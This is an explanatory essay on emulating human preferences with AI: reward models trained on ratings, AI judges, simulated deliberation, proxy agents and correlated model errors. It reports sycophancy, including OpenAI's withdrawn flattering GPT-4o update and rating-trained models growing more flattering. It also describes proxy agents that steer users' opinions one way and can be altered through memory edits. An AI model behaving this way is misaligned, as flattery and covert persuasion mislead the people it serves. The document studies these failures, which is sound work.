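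In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o days after releasing it because the model flattered users and agreed with them too readily. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, OpenAI explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this had probably weakened the reward that kept flattery in check. The update had done well in automated tests and trials with users. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway. In this case, a few testers' considered opinions were more informative than a large number of quick ratings.

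*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the most careful recent experiment, found a milder version of the same problem. After two years, 530 of the PRISM participants returned and talked to four models without knowing which was which. The four included a standard Llama model and a version of it trained on all the PRISM ratings from 2023. When participants saw one reply from each model, they chose the trained model's reply 28.5 per cent of the time and the standard model's 22 per cent. Two-year-old ratings therefore still predicted what people liked, which is good evidence for emulation. In addition, 92 per cent of participants said that their written instructions from 2023 still described what they wanted.

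However, training on the ratings also made the models write longer replies, flatter people more and act more like a friend. An AI grader scored flattery and friendliness only about half a point higher on a ten-point scale. Participants gave higher ratings to replies with these traits, even after the researchers adjusted for length. Each person rated a conversation lasting a few minutes, so the ratings couldn't show whether a flattering assistant would be good for them over a year. The researchers also trained the models directly on the comparisons instead of optimizing them heavily against a separate reward model, so the experiment probably understates the effects of heavier training.

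### Why trained models sound alike

Simulated surveys and ideas from language models show too little variety, as earlier sections described, and training on preferences is one likely cause. Robert Kirk and colleagues (not the PRISM group) reported in 2023 that models trained against a reward model gave less varied answers than models trained only on examples, but handled unfamiliar requests better. Xiao and colleagues cite Santurkar's finding that language models often put over 99 per cent of the probability on the most common opinion.

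The sharpening in the table explains part of this. *Verbalized Sampling*, the study that asked models for several jokes at once, adds another explanation, typicality bias. Raters tend to prefer text that feels familiar, even if it is no better. Suppose a rating equals the true quality of an answer plus α times the logarithm of its probability before training. Putting this into the formula for the trained model gives

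probability after training ∝ (probability before training)^(1 + α/β) × exp(quality/β).

If α is 0.5 and β is 0.1, the exponent is 6. A joke that was twice as likely as another, equally funny joke becomes 64 (2⁶) times as likely. If each rater leans slightly towards the familiar joke, a chatbot can end up always telling the same joke about coffee, even if no rater wants that.

### Replacing the raters too

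A reward model normally learns from people's ratings of answers, but developers can have a language model do the rating instead. They write down principles, such as being honest and avoiding harm, and the language model judges which of two answers follows them better. The reward model then learns from these judgments.

The argument for AI judges is that they apply the same instructions to every pair and don't get tired. A paid rater who has to compare two 2,000-word reports in ten minutes may just pick the one with better headings. In *LegalRewardBench*, automatic verdicts agreed with people about 80 per cent of the time, as often as people agreed with each other. By that measure, replacing one of the people with the AI would not reduce agreement. The check covered only about 67 pairs, so either figure could easily be off by several points, and the result may not carry over to matters of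 taste, where standards are less settled than in law.

Agreement among AI judges is weaker evidence. In *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026), four language models judged the same legal answers. They agreed 84.3 per cent of the time on whether an answer was faithful to its sources. But because most answers were faithful, they would have agreed 74.7 per cent of the time by chance, so their agreement beyond chance was only 38 per cent of the maximum possible. For whether an answer was correct, that figure was 77 per cent. Even if the four models agreed every time, they could all be making the same mistake.

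AI judges are also consistent where they shouldn't be. Zhang and colleagues found that the judges regularly name a winner when people disagree. This penalises a chatbot that asks what the user meant by an ambiguous request, or that declines a request some people consider unsafe. Consistency is valuable when there is a right answer, but a judge that picks the same side every time when there isn't one has the same fault as the flat model in the first section, which gave everyone the same rating.

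PRISM-X tested whether GPT-4o could stand in for particular people when judging AI models. Kirk and colleagues gave it each participant's background, values and written instructions, along with that person's four conversations, and asked it to rank the models as the person would. It picked the person's favourite 40.1 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. People's own ratings and rankings in the same session named the same favourite 68.8 per cent of the time, so GPT-4o got about a third of the way from guessing to people's own consistency. When it held the conversations itself instead of reading the real ones, its accuracy fell to 32.3 per cent.

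The stand-ins did far better for the whole group. Their scores for the four models correlated with people's scores at 0.98 or more. But four models are very few to compare, and the stand-ins that read the real conversations put the top two in the wrong order.

The order in which models appeared on the page affected the AI stand-ins' rankings much more than people's. Stand-ins that held their own conversations ranked the first model best 45 per cent of the time and the last model best 7 per cent of the time, while people ranked the model in each position best between 23 and 29 per cent of the time. Shuffling the order prevents this bias from favouring any one model overall, but each individual ranking remains unreliable.

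Simulated users also chose safe subjects like remote work and universal basic income, and avoided abortion, immigration and recent news, which real participants brought up. The simulated users flattered the chatbots far more than people did. The chatbots in turn behaved differently with them, so a developer who tested only on simulated users would measure behaviour that real users won't see.

### Modelling the disagreement

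One repair is to have the reward model predict a range of ratings for each answer instead of a single score. Zhang and colleagues built a version that predicts how ratings vary between people, and tested whether it could tell contested pairs of answers from uncontested ones. They measured this with AUROC, the chance that a model ranks a random contested pair as more contested than a random uncontested one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. Their version scored 0.16 higher than standard reward models.

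Two newer designs follow the same idea. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) describes reward models that predict an average and a spread. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) describes models that can also represent two separate camps, for example if half of the raters give an answer 1 and the other half give it 5. Their predictions had multiple peaks more often on examples where people had disagreed more. These designs keep information that a single score discards, but the developer still has to decide how the chatbot should use it. The chatbot could present both sides, ask the user a question, or side with the larger camp as before.

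Nash learning doesn't use a single score. The developer trains the language model so that no rival model's answers would, on average, beat its own in a vote. If majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, any ranking has to ignore one of those majorities, whereas a model trained with Nash learning gives each answer some of the time. Halpern and colleagues report that, when each person makes only one comparison, Nash learning also has the best possible guarantee against choosing answers that are bad for people on average. But it doesn't protect minorities. In the example about the street, the answer for closure beats both others by 60 to 40, so a chatbot trained this way would give that answer every time.

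Researchers who work on pluralistic alignment want AI systems to serve people who hold different values. Asked about the street, a chatbot could set out the main positions in one answer, adapt to what the user says she cares about, or give different answers about as often as the public holds them. The last option would help a pollster but do little for a resident who wants advice, because she would get the opinion of a neighbour picked at random.

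### A model for each person

Personalized reward models avoid compromise by learning each user's preferences separately. PRISM-X included a version of the trained model that also learned a short numerical code for each participant from their own ratings. Participants chose this version 31.8 per cent of the time, compared with 28.5 per cent for the version trained on everyone's ratings together. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for the number of tests. Participants rated the personal version 1.5 points higher on a 100-point scale.

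This resembles the mega-study's finding that a person's 500 answers added little to her demographic details. Most of the benefit came from learning what people in general like. Another possible reason, Kirk and colleagues suggest, is that people returned to the same subjects as two years before, so the pooled model had in effect already adapted to them. The experiment's fourth model, whose prompt described the participant, did worse than the standard model, mostly because its replies were shorter. A larger model with a better prompt might do much better.

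In *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents*, Fell (2026) asked 12 people in the UK to each help write the description behind an AI agent that would represent their preferences about energy use at home. Most came to feel that the agent represented them well, and some thought it expressed their preferences better than they could. But when the people and their agents separately answered questions about topics such as power interruptions, their answers matched only some of the time. The agents were also more decisive and differed less from one another than the people did. Fell concludes that taking part can make people trust an agent too much. The sample was small, but the results suggest that a person's approval of an agent is a poor substitute for comparing the agent's answers with the person's own.

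### Are preferences the right target?

These repairs all try to capture preferences more accurately. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that preferences are the wrong target, and that people work out what they prefer from their reasons and values, often only when asked. A resident may value both quiet streets and her friend's struggling café without having a fixed rate at which she would trade one for the other. A reward model always sets such a rate, because it gives every answer a number. Her preferences may also change, and it is unclear which version an AI should then satisfy.

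Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that AI systems instead follow standards suited to their role, such as those of a good assistant, and that everyone affected take part in setting them. Professions already work somewhat like this. A customer with a cold may be happiest with a pharmacist who hands over antibiotics, and rate her highly for it. A good pharmacist refuses and explains why, and most customers would probably endorse that rule on reflection, even if they resent it at the time. A reward model trained on ratings given at the time would learn to favor handing over the antibiotics.

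People disagree about standards too. Halpern and colleagues point out that a written set of principles for an AI itself combines many people's views, and somebody still has to decide what to do when two principles conflict. Standards also have to be general, while ratings can capture details that nobody thought to write down. Developers will therefore probably need both, using the standards to limit what a high rating can justify.

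A rater can compare two answers in a minute, and a model can learn to imitate her choices. The proposal instead requires people to agree on how an assistant should behave, for example when a user wants flattery. To agree, they have to give reasons, hear objections and sometimes concede, and a record of which answers they chose contains very little of that.

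## Opinions that form or change through thinking and discussion

Psychologists have found that people often construct a preference when someone asks for it, using whatever the question brings to mind, so a different way of asking can produce a different preference. Developers of reward models and digital twins, however, usually assume that people already have preferences for a model to copy.

### Choosing a bet and pricing it

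Lichtenstein and Slovic (1972), in *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, tested this in a Las Vegas casino, where 44 people gambled with their own money. The players first chose between pairs of bets that were worth the same on average. In one pair, the safe bet had 10 chances in 12 of winning 9 chips and otherwise lost 3. The long shot had 3 chances in 12 of winning 91 chips and otherwise lost 21. Each is worth 7 chips:

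10/12 × 9 − 2/12 × 3 = 7

3/12 × 91 − 9/12 × 21 = 7.

Later, the players saw each bet on its own and named the lowest price at which they would sell it. The dealer spun a roulette wheel to set his offer. If the offer matched or beat the player's price, the player sold the bet for the amount offered. Otherwise, the player had to play it. The price affected only whether players sold, not how much they received, so they had no reason to exaggerate.

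In 185 of the 229 cases in which players had chosen the safe bet (81 per cent), they put a higher price on the long shot, even though anyone who prefers the safe bet should want more chips for it. When players had chosen the long shot, they put a higher price on the safe bet only 10 per cent of the time.

Lichtenstein and Slovic think that people who have to name a price start from the amount they could win and don't adjust it enough for the risk. The 91 chips therefore raise the price of the long shot, but have less influence when people choose between the bets. To rule out the possibility that players set high prices just because they enjoyed gambling and didn't want to sell, the experiment included bets that lost money on average, which players could pay to get rid of. Players who had chosen the long shot from one of these pairs usually paid more to avoid it than to avoid the safe bet.

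Carelessness doesn't seem to explain the reversals either. Lichtenstein and Slovic interviewed a student who chose the safer of two bets all three times he was asked. He also bid on each bet three times, always offering 400 points for the safer one and between 500 and 650 for the other. When Lichtenstein asked if he was satisfied with his bids and choices, the student said he was.

### Is there anything for a model to copy?

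Slovic (1995), in *The construction of preference*, asked in what sense preferences exist if people rank the same options differently depending on how they are asked. This is a serious problem for a digital twin. Suppose the council can either widen the pavement, which is cheap and certain to work, or bid for national funding to build a grand new square. If people treat these options like the bets, the pharmacist might choose the pavement but say she would pay more council tax for the square. Her twin would then have no single true ranking to recover, because hers depends on the question.

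However, her twin might be able to predict both answers. Lichtenstein and Slovic predicted the direction of the reversals without knowing anything about the individual players. The pricing method that distorted people's answers also made them easier to predict. Someone who always guessed that players would choose the long shot would have been right 53 per cent of the time, compared with 86 per cent (415 of 484 pairs) for someone who always guessed that they would put the higher price on it.

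Even when people have no stored answer, a model could therefore predict what they will say if they construct their answers in a regular way and the model knows how the question will be asked. Language models don't yet reproduce these regularities reliably. As described earlier, twins showed almost no anchoring on a question whose answer they knew, and in a new experiment they showed no preference for preselected options, although people did.

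Predicting both of the pharmacist's answers wouldn't tell the council which one to act on. Asking her once wouldn't either, since the council would only get the answer to whichever question it asked. But if somebody points out the conflict, she can think about it and decide which answer she stands by, and her decision may depend on arguments she hasn't heard yet.

### When real people deliberate

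The political scientist James Fishkin developed the deliberative poll in the 1980s to find out what the public would think if it had time to consider an issue. *DeliberationBench* (2026) describes the steps. Organisers survey a random sample of citizens, then give them balanced briefing materials. The citizens discuss the issue in small groups, put questions to competing experts, and answer the survey again. Average opinions often change substantially, and participants learn facts about the issue. Political opponents can also move closer together, though less so on symbolic questions of identity than on complex policies.

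For America in One Room, a deliberative poll held in 2019, the research organisation NORC recruited 526 registered voters to discuss immigration, healthcare, the economy, the environment and foreign policy. In *Before You Poll with LLMs*, Wali and Tayyab (2026) analysed five of the survey's questions about supporters of the opposing party, such as whether "those people" think clearly. Taking part reduced hostility only slightly, by an average of 0.21 points on a scale from 0 to 10. The drop was 0.37 among Republicans and 0.07 among Democrats.

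An AI system can also help people deliberate without replacing them. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler et al., 2024) tested a system called the Habermas Machine. Each member of a small group writes down an opinion, and a language model drafts several statements that the whole group might accept. A reward model predicts how each member would rank the drafts, and the system picks the one with the best predicted rankings overall. The members then criticise that draft, and the language model revises it. In experiments with several thousand people in Britain, participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56 per cent of the time.

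The Habermas Machine therefore relies on emulation to choose a draft, but real people can correct its mistakes. If the draft says that residents support closing the street all day, the pharmacist can object that her medicines arrive by van at eight, and the next version can allow for that. The system still has considerable influence because members see one another's views mainly through its drafts, so an objection that it leaves out twice may never reach the rest of the group.

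### Simulated discussions compared with real ones

A council could save more money by simulating the participants too. Researchers have simulated many debates, but few have compared one with a real discussion among matched people given the same question and information. Most of the good comparisons are from 2025 and 2026, and each covers only part of what happens in a deliberation.

Wali and Tayyab gave language models the demographic details of the America in One Room participants, then asked the models the same questions before and after a balanced briefing. The table shows how much hostility to the other party changed.

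| | Average change, on a scale from 0 to 10 |
|---|---|
| Real participants | −0.21 |
| GPT-5.1 | +0.50 |
| DeepSeek V3 | +0.02 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −1.04 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −1.36 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −1.42 |

A council that relied on GPT-5.1 would conclude that informing people makes them hate each other more, and one that relied on Llama would expect a briefing to work almost seven times as well as the real event did. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the real participants also talked to each other and to experts. When Wali and Tayyab let the simulated participants see one another's responses, GPT-5.1's error shrank, but the change in Gemini's simulated participants grew from 6.5 to 18 times the change in the real ones.

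Wali and Tayyab also replaced the briefing with encyclopedia articles on subjects like gardening, chess and the history of pasta. Hostility then fell by 0.75 points in both GPT-5.1 and Gemini. They take this as evidence that political content triggers GPT-5.1's increase in hostility. But it also suggests that much of Gemini's apparent open-mindedness isn't a response to the arguments, since the unrelated articles produced over half of the briefing's effect.

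Jang, Min and colleagues (2026), in *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, tested newer models on a 2017 South Korean deliberative poll about whether to resume building two nuclear reactors. Among panel members who took a side, 57.0 per cent favoured resuming at first, 59.3 per cent after studying the issue and 59.2 per cent after three days of deliberation. For each of six models, the researchers created 498 simulated citizens from real people's answers to the first survey, with details such as their age, occupation and party.

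Before any discussion, support for resuming construction ranged from 29 per cent in one model to 89 per cent in another. Reading summaries of both sides' arguments lowered support in five of the six models, although it had risen slightly in the real panel. The simulated citizens then debated in groups of six, and every model ended with a majority for halting construction. When the researchers asked directly, all six models correctly identified the real panel's recommendation, which was to resume construction.

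The real panel's support barely moved during the deliberation, so a model that repeated the previous figure would have predicted it very accurately. The published data also don't show how many individuals changed their minds in opposite directions, and the simulated debates were much simpler than the real panel's three days with experts and moderators. The test is therefore better evidence that these simulations get the overall result wrong than that they misrepresent how individuals deliberate.

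Jang and colleagues also tested whether discussion caused the simulated citizens to change their minds. In some runs, each simulated citizen took its turns without seeing what the others had written. In every model, support for resuming ended within 9 percentage points of the result with discussion. In separate debates on Korean environmental and family policy, between 35 and 50 per cent of simulated citizens changed sides, but the groups' final positions were again nearly the same without any exchange. AI judges rated these monologues at least as highly as the debates for reasoning and respect. A council therefore couldn't tell from a thoughtful transcript whether the simulated citizens had influenced one another.

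### Agreeing too easily

Simulated groups often reach more agreement than real ones. Shao (2026), in *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, used a well-known puzzle in which people choose which cards to turn over to test a rule. Each card has a letter on one side and a number on the other, and the rule might be that every card with a vowel has an even number on the back. The right choice is to turn over the cards showing vowels and odd numbers, but most people get this wrong.

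Shao simulated 100 real groups that had discussed the puzzle online, using a language model for each member that started from that person's first answer. Of the 45 real groups in which everyone had spoken, 51 per cent ended in full agreement. The simulated versions did so 85 per cent of the time, or 96 per cent when the model reasoned before answering. Across all 100 groups, a fifth of the people stayed silent, but almost none of the simulated members did. Depending on how one counts the silent members, between 24 and 57 per cent of all the human groups reached agreement, which is still well below the simulated figures.

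When Shao replaced the letters and numbers with words like "maple" and "lantern", so that the model couldn't recall the standard solution, the reasoning version still reached agreement in 99 per cent of groups. But in 74 per cent of groups, everyone agreed on a wrong answer, so agreement was a poor sign of good deliberation.

Unlike the Korean debates, these discussions sometimes had a large effect. Without the reasoning step, hiding the other members' messages cut agreement from 87 to 31 per cent. In a study of 20 students discussing the ethics of AI in hiring, Shao found that the simulated groups moved towards agreement less than the real ones did. So one can't correct a simulation by always assuming that real people would agree less.

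Training a model on real discussions can bring the amount by which opinions converge in simulated groups closer to that in real ones. For *DEBATE*, Chuang, Tu and colleagues (2025) collected complete records of 2,788 Americans discussing 107 controversial topics in groups of four. Each person rated a statement privately from 1 to 6, chatted with the other three one at a time, and rated it again. The researchers then simulated the same groups with digital twins, each given one person's demographic details and first opinion. On average, the standard deviation of opinions within a group fell by 0.10 in the real groups and by 0.34 when the twins ran on a small Llama model. After the model was fine-tuned on other groups' conversations, it fell by 0.06.

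One participant distrusted the mainstream news and still did after three conversations. Without fine-tuning, the participant's AI twin moved from one end of the scale to the other, and its response described "a change of heart". The fine-tuned twin stayed close to the person's view. Fine-tuning also helped on topics absent from the training data, which is good evidence that people change their minds in ways a model can partly learn. But this training used conversations among more than 2,000 real people, and some differences remained in how the twins updated their opinions. Each session also lasted only half an hour, and Pew's twins did not reproduce a real fall in presidential approval over three months, so it isn't safe to assume that the same method would predict what residents think after months of argument about their own street.

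Jang and colleagues suggest using simulated deliberation to find arguments instead of predicting opinions. During a debate, their simulated citizens nearly doubled the number of different reasons they gave, and most gave reasons for both sides. This seems a sensible use, because residents can judge an argument for themselves even if no real person has made it. But the researchers had no record of real people's arguments to compare with, so they couldn't check which ones were missing from the simulation.

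### Lives that people haven't lived

Thinking and discussion may not be enough for people to know what they will want if a decision would lead to a new kind of life. *Transformative Experience* (2014), by the philosopher L. A. Paul, discusses choices such as having a first child. A woman can't fully know what being a parent will be like for her until she becomes one, and the experience may also change what she cares about. She might value her career above everything now and care much less about it afterwards. So asking her today doesn't reliably show how she will value her life as a parent.

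When a woman is deciding whether to have a child, a model could learn from thousands of people who already have. If it has records of similar women from before and after they became mothers, it might predict her later satisfaction better than she can by imagining it. People already use this method when they ask friends whether parenthood was worth it. This is one of the few cases where a model has a plausible advantage over a person's own judgement, because it can draw on experiences the person lacks.

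The model's prediction may be wrong, however, because most of the parents in its data wanted children, and their answers may not apply to a woman who is unsure. Suppose that 90 per cent of people who expect to enjoy parenthood are glad they had children, but only 50 per cent of people who are unsure would be. If nearly all the parents in the data expected to enjoy parenthood, the model will predict close to 90 per cent for everyone. Parents may also be reluctant to admit regret, even to themselves.

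Even an accurate prediction of how someone's values would change doesn't settle whether she should choose the change. Paul imagines someone who can become a vampire. All the vampires say they love it, but becoming one has changed what they value. Someone who finds drinking blood repulsive could accept that she would enjoy it afterwards and still reasonably refuse. A model could predict her later values correctly, but that wouldn't explain why they should override her present ones. Proposals to extrapolate what people would want after centuries of reflection have the same problem on a much larger scale.

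Paul suggests that people can treat such a choice as deciding whether to discover who they would become. A woman can't learn from other people's data whether she wants to make that discovery. The shopping street is an easier case because residents who have never lived on a car-free street can learn what it is like from a short trial.

### Agents that shape the views they represent

Companies are also developing AI agents that act on people's stated preferences, for example by choosing an energy tariff. *Too Open for Opinion* (2025) discusses a political version called "proxy citizens", which represent people's preferences in civic processes. Such an agent can change the view it is supposed to copy, or keep acting on that view after the person has changed their mind.

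In Fell's study of energy agents, described earlier, some people preferred their agent's answer to their own and changed their minds, which sometimes seemed helpful. One participant had opposed automatic control of appliances, but realised from the agent's response that he really objected to control by an outside company. A friend could have helped him in the same way. Another participant thought that cheaper energy for poor households should depend on when they used it, partly so that people wouldn't watch television all day. The agent pointed out that some households would struggle to change their habits. The participant then praised the agent for capturing "everything that I would want", although it had argued against the view they had just given.

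If people construct their preferences as they go along, it is hard to say whether the agent clarified this participant's view or replaced it. But friends would probably push people in various directions, while agents can all push in the same one. Fell asked about slowing electric car charging when there is little renewable power. Whenever a person and their agent took opposite sides, the agent supported the proposal and the person opposed it. A thousand copies of one model could move a whole town towards the same opinion without any individual user noticing.

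An agent's opinions can also become fixed. One of Fell's participants opposed cheaper tariffs for poor households, and the agent only took the same position after Fell's procedure added it to the agent's description. The agent later opposed a related proposal, but by then the participant was neutral. In simulated debates run by Jang and colleagues, adding one line that restated a simulated citizen's starting position made that citizen much less likely to change sides. But when the researchers presented an opposing argument as something the simulated citizen had said earlier, between 81 and 93 per cent switched sides. Anyone who can edit an agent's memory may therefore be able to change its opinions easily.

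People are poorly placed to catch these errors. Fell's participants judged their agents before the agents' answers were compared with their own. During the interviews, they mostly saw the agents succeed, because they could correct any failures. Fell also suggests that people accept fairly general descriptions of themselves as personal, and think more highly of things they helped to make.

At first, participants wanted agents to give advice and to act only with explicit permission. Requiring permission would catch some mistakes, but people also wanted an agent because they found energy tariffs tedious, so many will probably approve its suggestions without reading them closely. An agent could reduce this problem by asking about only a few important decisions and by having the person answer before it shows its own view.

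### Permission to decide

Even a perfect prediction of someone's answer doesn't replace asking for their permission. Suppose the pharmacist's twin correctly predicts that she would let the council store building materials in her yard. The council should still ask her before using the yard. The prediction shows that she would probably agree, but only she, or someone she has authorised, can give permission.

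Predicting people's votes also doesn't give anyone the authority to make a public decision for them. A council that correctly filled in every resident's ballot would know who was going to win, but it wouldn't have held an election. Residents are entitled to decide the matter themselves, and to change their minds at the last moment or vote for a silly reason.

The main reply is that prediction can serve people who can't be asked, such as the unconscious patients discussed earlier. If no one predicts a patient's wishes, her doctors or relatives still decide for her, but with less information. Small children, people with advanced dementia, and residents who haven't been born yet are in a similar position.

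This is a good argument for emulation in those cases, but it doesn't extend to people who are merely slow or expensive to ask. A council can't consult every resident about every bench, but it can survey some of them or leave the decision to councillors, whose authority comes from real votes.

People can also authorise a prediction in advance. Most of Fell's participants were willing to give general consent for others to use their agents, and most wanted to hear about each use and be able to opt out. A patient could agree, while she is well, that doctors should consult a model of her if she loses consciousness. She might instead want her husband to decide, even if she knows the model would predict her wishes more accurately. Doctors can ask her which she wants while she can still answer.

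## How many real people a model is worth

Even if residents allow the council to use predictions, it still has to decide how far to trust them. The council could easily collect 100,000 simulated answers, but whether they would be more informative than a survey of 100 people depends largely on whether the errors in the simulated answers are independent of one another.

### Why a thousand answers can be worth two

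Suppose a council averages n answers, each of which is wrong by some amount, and the errors in any two answers have a correlation of ρ. The average is then as accurate as the average of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent answers. This is the effective sample size, and the formula is usually credited to the survey statistician Leslie Kish. If ρ is 0, every answer counts in full. If ρ is 0.5, 1,000 answers count as 1,000 ÷ 500.5, or about 2.

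| Correlation of errors | 10 answers | 100 answers | 1,000 answers | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | none |
| 0.01 | 9.2 | 50 | 91 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

The upper limit is 1/ρ, so even a correlation of 0.1 means that a million answers are worth no more than 10.

Answers from one language model share errors because they come from the same training. If the model overestimates how much people in this town like driving, it will do so for the hundredth simulated resident as well as the first. Random word choices and different personas add errors that vary from answer to answer, and averaging removes those but leaves the shared error unchanged. In the formula, ρ is the shared error's fraction of the total error variance across many questions.

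*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026) measured how much error a model's answers share, using Fermi questions, which ask for quantities that people can only estimate roughly. Fifteen openly available models gave 2.5 million answers to 529 questions. The errors in two answers from the same model had a correlation of 0.906, so 30 answers were worth only 1.10 independent ones. For a typical model, averaging 30 answers reduced the error by 1.7 per cent, compared with 74 to 79 per cent if the errors had been free to cancel out.

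All 15 models overestimated small quantities and underestimated large ones, and asking the same model again can't correct that. Letting copies of a model debate didn't help either. After three rounds, the spread of answers within a group had fallen by 93 per cent, but the shared error was almost unchanged.

A random sample of residents doesn't have this problem. Each resident's opinion differs from the town's average, but knowing one person's difference doesn't help predict another's, so ρ is 0. Real surveys fall short of this because people who agree to take part may differ from those who don't. This error is also shared, and a larger survey doesn't remove it.

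### When diversity helps

The social scientist Scott Page is known for a result about crowds called the diversity prediction theorem:

(error of the average)² = average squared error of the individuals − variance of their guesses.

Suppose 50 delivery vans use the shopping street each day. The pharmacist guesses 40, the courier 52 and the café owner 64. Their average is 52, so its squared error is 4. Their individual squared errors are 100, 4 and 196, which average 100. The guesses differ from their average by −12, 0 and 12, so their variance is 96. Subtracting this variance from the average individual squared error gives the squared error of the average, 100 − 96 = 4. Three answers from one model might be 63, 64 and 65. Their variance is only 0.67, so averaging them reduces the squared error only from 196.67 to 196.

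The theorem is true of any set of numbers, so it doesn't show that more varied guesses are better. If a higher temperature changed the model's answers to 44, 64 and 84, their variance would rise by 266, but so would the average squared error of the individual answers. The average would still be 64, so it would be no more accurate. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (Douven, 2026) therefore defines useful diversity as weakly correlated errors and distinguishes it from mere spread.

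In 2004, Page and the economist Lu Hong made the bolder claim that a diverse group can do better than a group of the most able individuals. They simulated problem solvers who looked for the highest of 2,000 numbers arranged in a circle. Each solver had its own rule for how many places to look ahead, and when one got stuck, another took over from there. On average, ten solvers chosen at random found higher numbers than the ten who had done best alone. The best solvers tended to have similar rules, so they got stuck in the same places.

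Hong and Page also proved a theorem to this effect. In 2014 the mathematician Abigail Thompson argued that it is close to trivial, because it assumes that wherever one solver gets stuck, some other solver in the pool can make progress. A large enough random group is then bound to succeed, while the group of the most able can consist of many copies of one solver. She also thought the simulation showed the value of randomness in a search and had little to do with diversity among people.

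Her criticism seems right, so the theorem can't show that a random group of residents would plan a street better than a traffic engineer or a good model. But the point about copies still holds, because copies of one model share their blind spots, as the simulated pharmacists in HCH do.

### Different models make the same mistakes

The council could use models from several companies, which would help if the models made different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested this with published answers to multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard of 71 models, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On a second, with 349 models, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent.

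The study had no human comparison, and people who answered wrongly would presumably also agree more often than chance, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. But it is worrying that more accurate models had more similar errors, even when different companies had built them. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found the same trend among 130 models, after adjusting for the agreement that accuracy alone would produce.

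Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which each firm interviews the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, about 0.3 per cent (0.75²⁰) of applicants would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20 per cent got none. Some of those applicants were surely unsuited to the job, but when one model underrates a suitable applicant, the others often will too.

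*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) reports the most relevant test for emulation, because the right answer was the one most people gave. Nine models from seven families read pairs of sentences and judged whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it, or did neither. For each pair, 100 people had answered the same question. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which makes the nine models equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges.

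The majority vote of the nine models matched the human majority 72.0 per cent of the time, compared with 71.8 per cent for the best single model. Kohli estimated that nine independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94 per cent. When all nine models agreed, they were right 90.9 per cent of the time, compared with the 99.99 per cent expected of independent judges.

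The average error correlation between pairs of models can understate how often a whole group is wrong together. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.46 among 15 leading models. From this, a standard statistical model predicted that all 15 would be wrong together on about 0.1 per cent of questions, but they were all wrong on 3.3 per cent.

A majority vote among models sometimes misses a correct answer that at least one of them gave. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models answered correctly on 98.4 per cent of questions. But models that were wrong usually chose the same wrong answer, so the majority vote was right on only 84.3 per cent of questions, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best single model.

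Mixing strong and weak models makes their errors somewhat more independent. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) examined AI judges that choose the better of two answers. On one benchmark, the error correlation was 0.42 between leading models from different companies and 0.07 between a leading model and a typical openly available one. However, the weaker judges make more mistakes, and the most independent panel did not always have the most accurate vote.

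### What success at forecasting shows

An AI forecaster can do very well without being independent of other models. In 2026, an AI system won one of the seasonal cups run by Metaculus, a website where participants give probabilities for future events and are scored on them once the outcomes are known. Luck affects who comes first in any single season, but the win is still strong evidence that AI can compete with good human forecasters.

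Using several AI forecasters may add little to using one. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found that their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. At that correlation, three models are worth 1.2 independent ones. The paper cites typical correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters, so three people at 0.2 are worth 2.1 independent ones. But at 0.2, even a huge crowd of people is worth only 5 independent forecasters, so an AI much more accurate than the crowd's individual members could beat it.

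For factual questions, then, the case for replacing people can be very strong. If the council wants to know whether closing the street will reduce air pollution, it should use the most accurate forecaster it can find, and residents have no special authority. Preferences are different because the resident's own judgement determines whether a prediction is right. An AI might know more about pollution than the pharmacist does, but if it predicts that she would choose a full closure and she chooses something else after considering the question, the prediction was wrong.

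However, the share of residents who will vote for closure is also a fact that an AI could forecast. AI forecasters will probably become good at this where there are regular polls and elections, but their forecasts would then depend on other people continuing to ask the public. Forecasting tournaments also reveal mistakes, because the outcome eventually becomes known. If the council replaces its survey with a forecast, it may never find out that the forecast was wrong.

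### How many respondents a model replaces

In *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?*, Huang, Wu and Wang (2025) developed a way to express a model's accuracy as a number of people. They start with questions real people have already answered. For each question, they take some number of simulated answers and calculate a margin of error, much as a pollster would for real answers. They then check how often the resulting range contains the human average.

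In one example from Huang and colleagues, real people give a certain answer 40 per cent of the time and simulated people give it 60 per cent of the time. A range for the human figure estimated from six or fewer simulated answers is too wide to be useful, and one estimated from 18 or more is so narrow that it excludes the true figure. The researchers look for the largest number of simulated answers at which the range still contains the human average about as often as it should. After removing the effect of some extra width they built into the range, they treat the result as the number of real people the model is worth. They compare the model to a call centre staffed by that many people, where further calls only reach the same people again.

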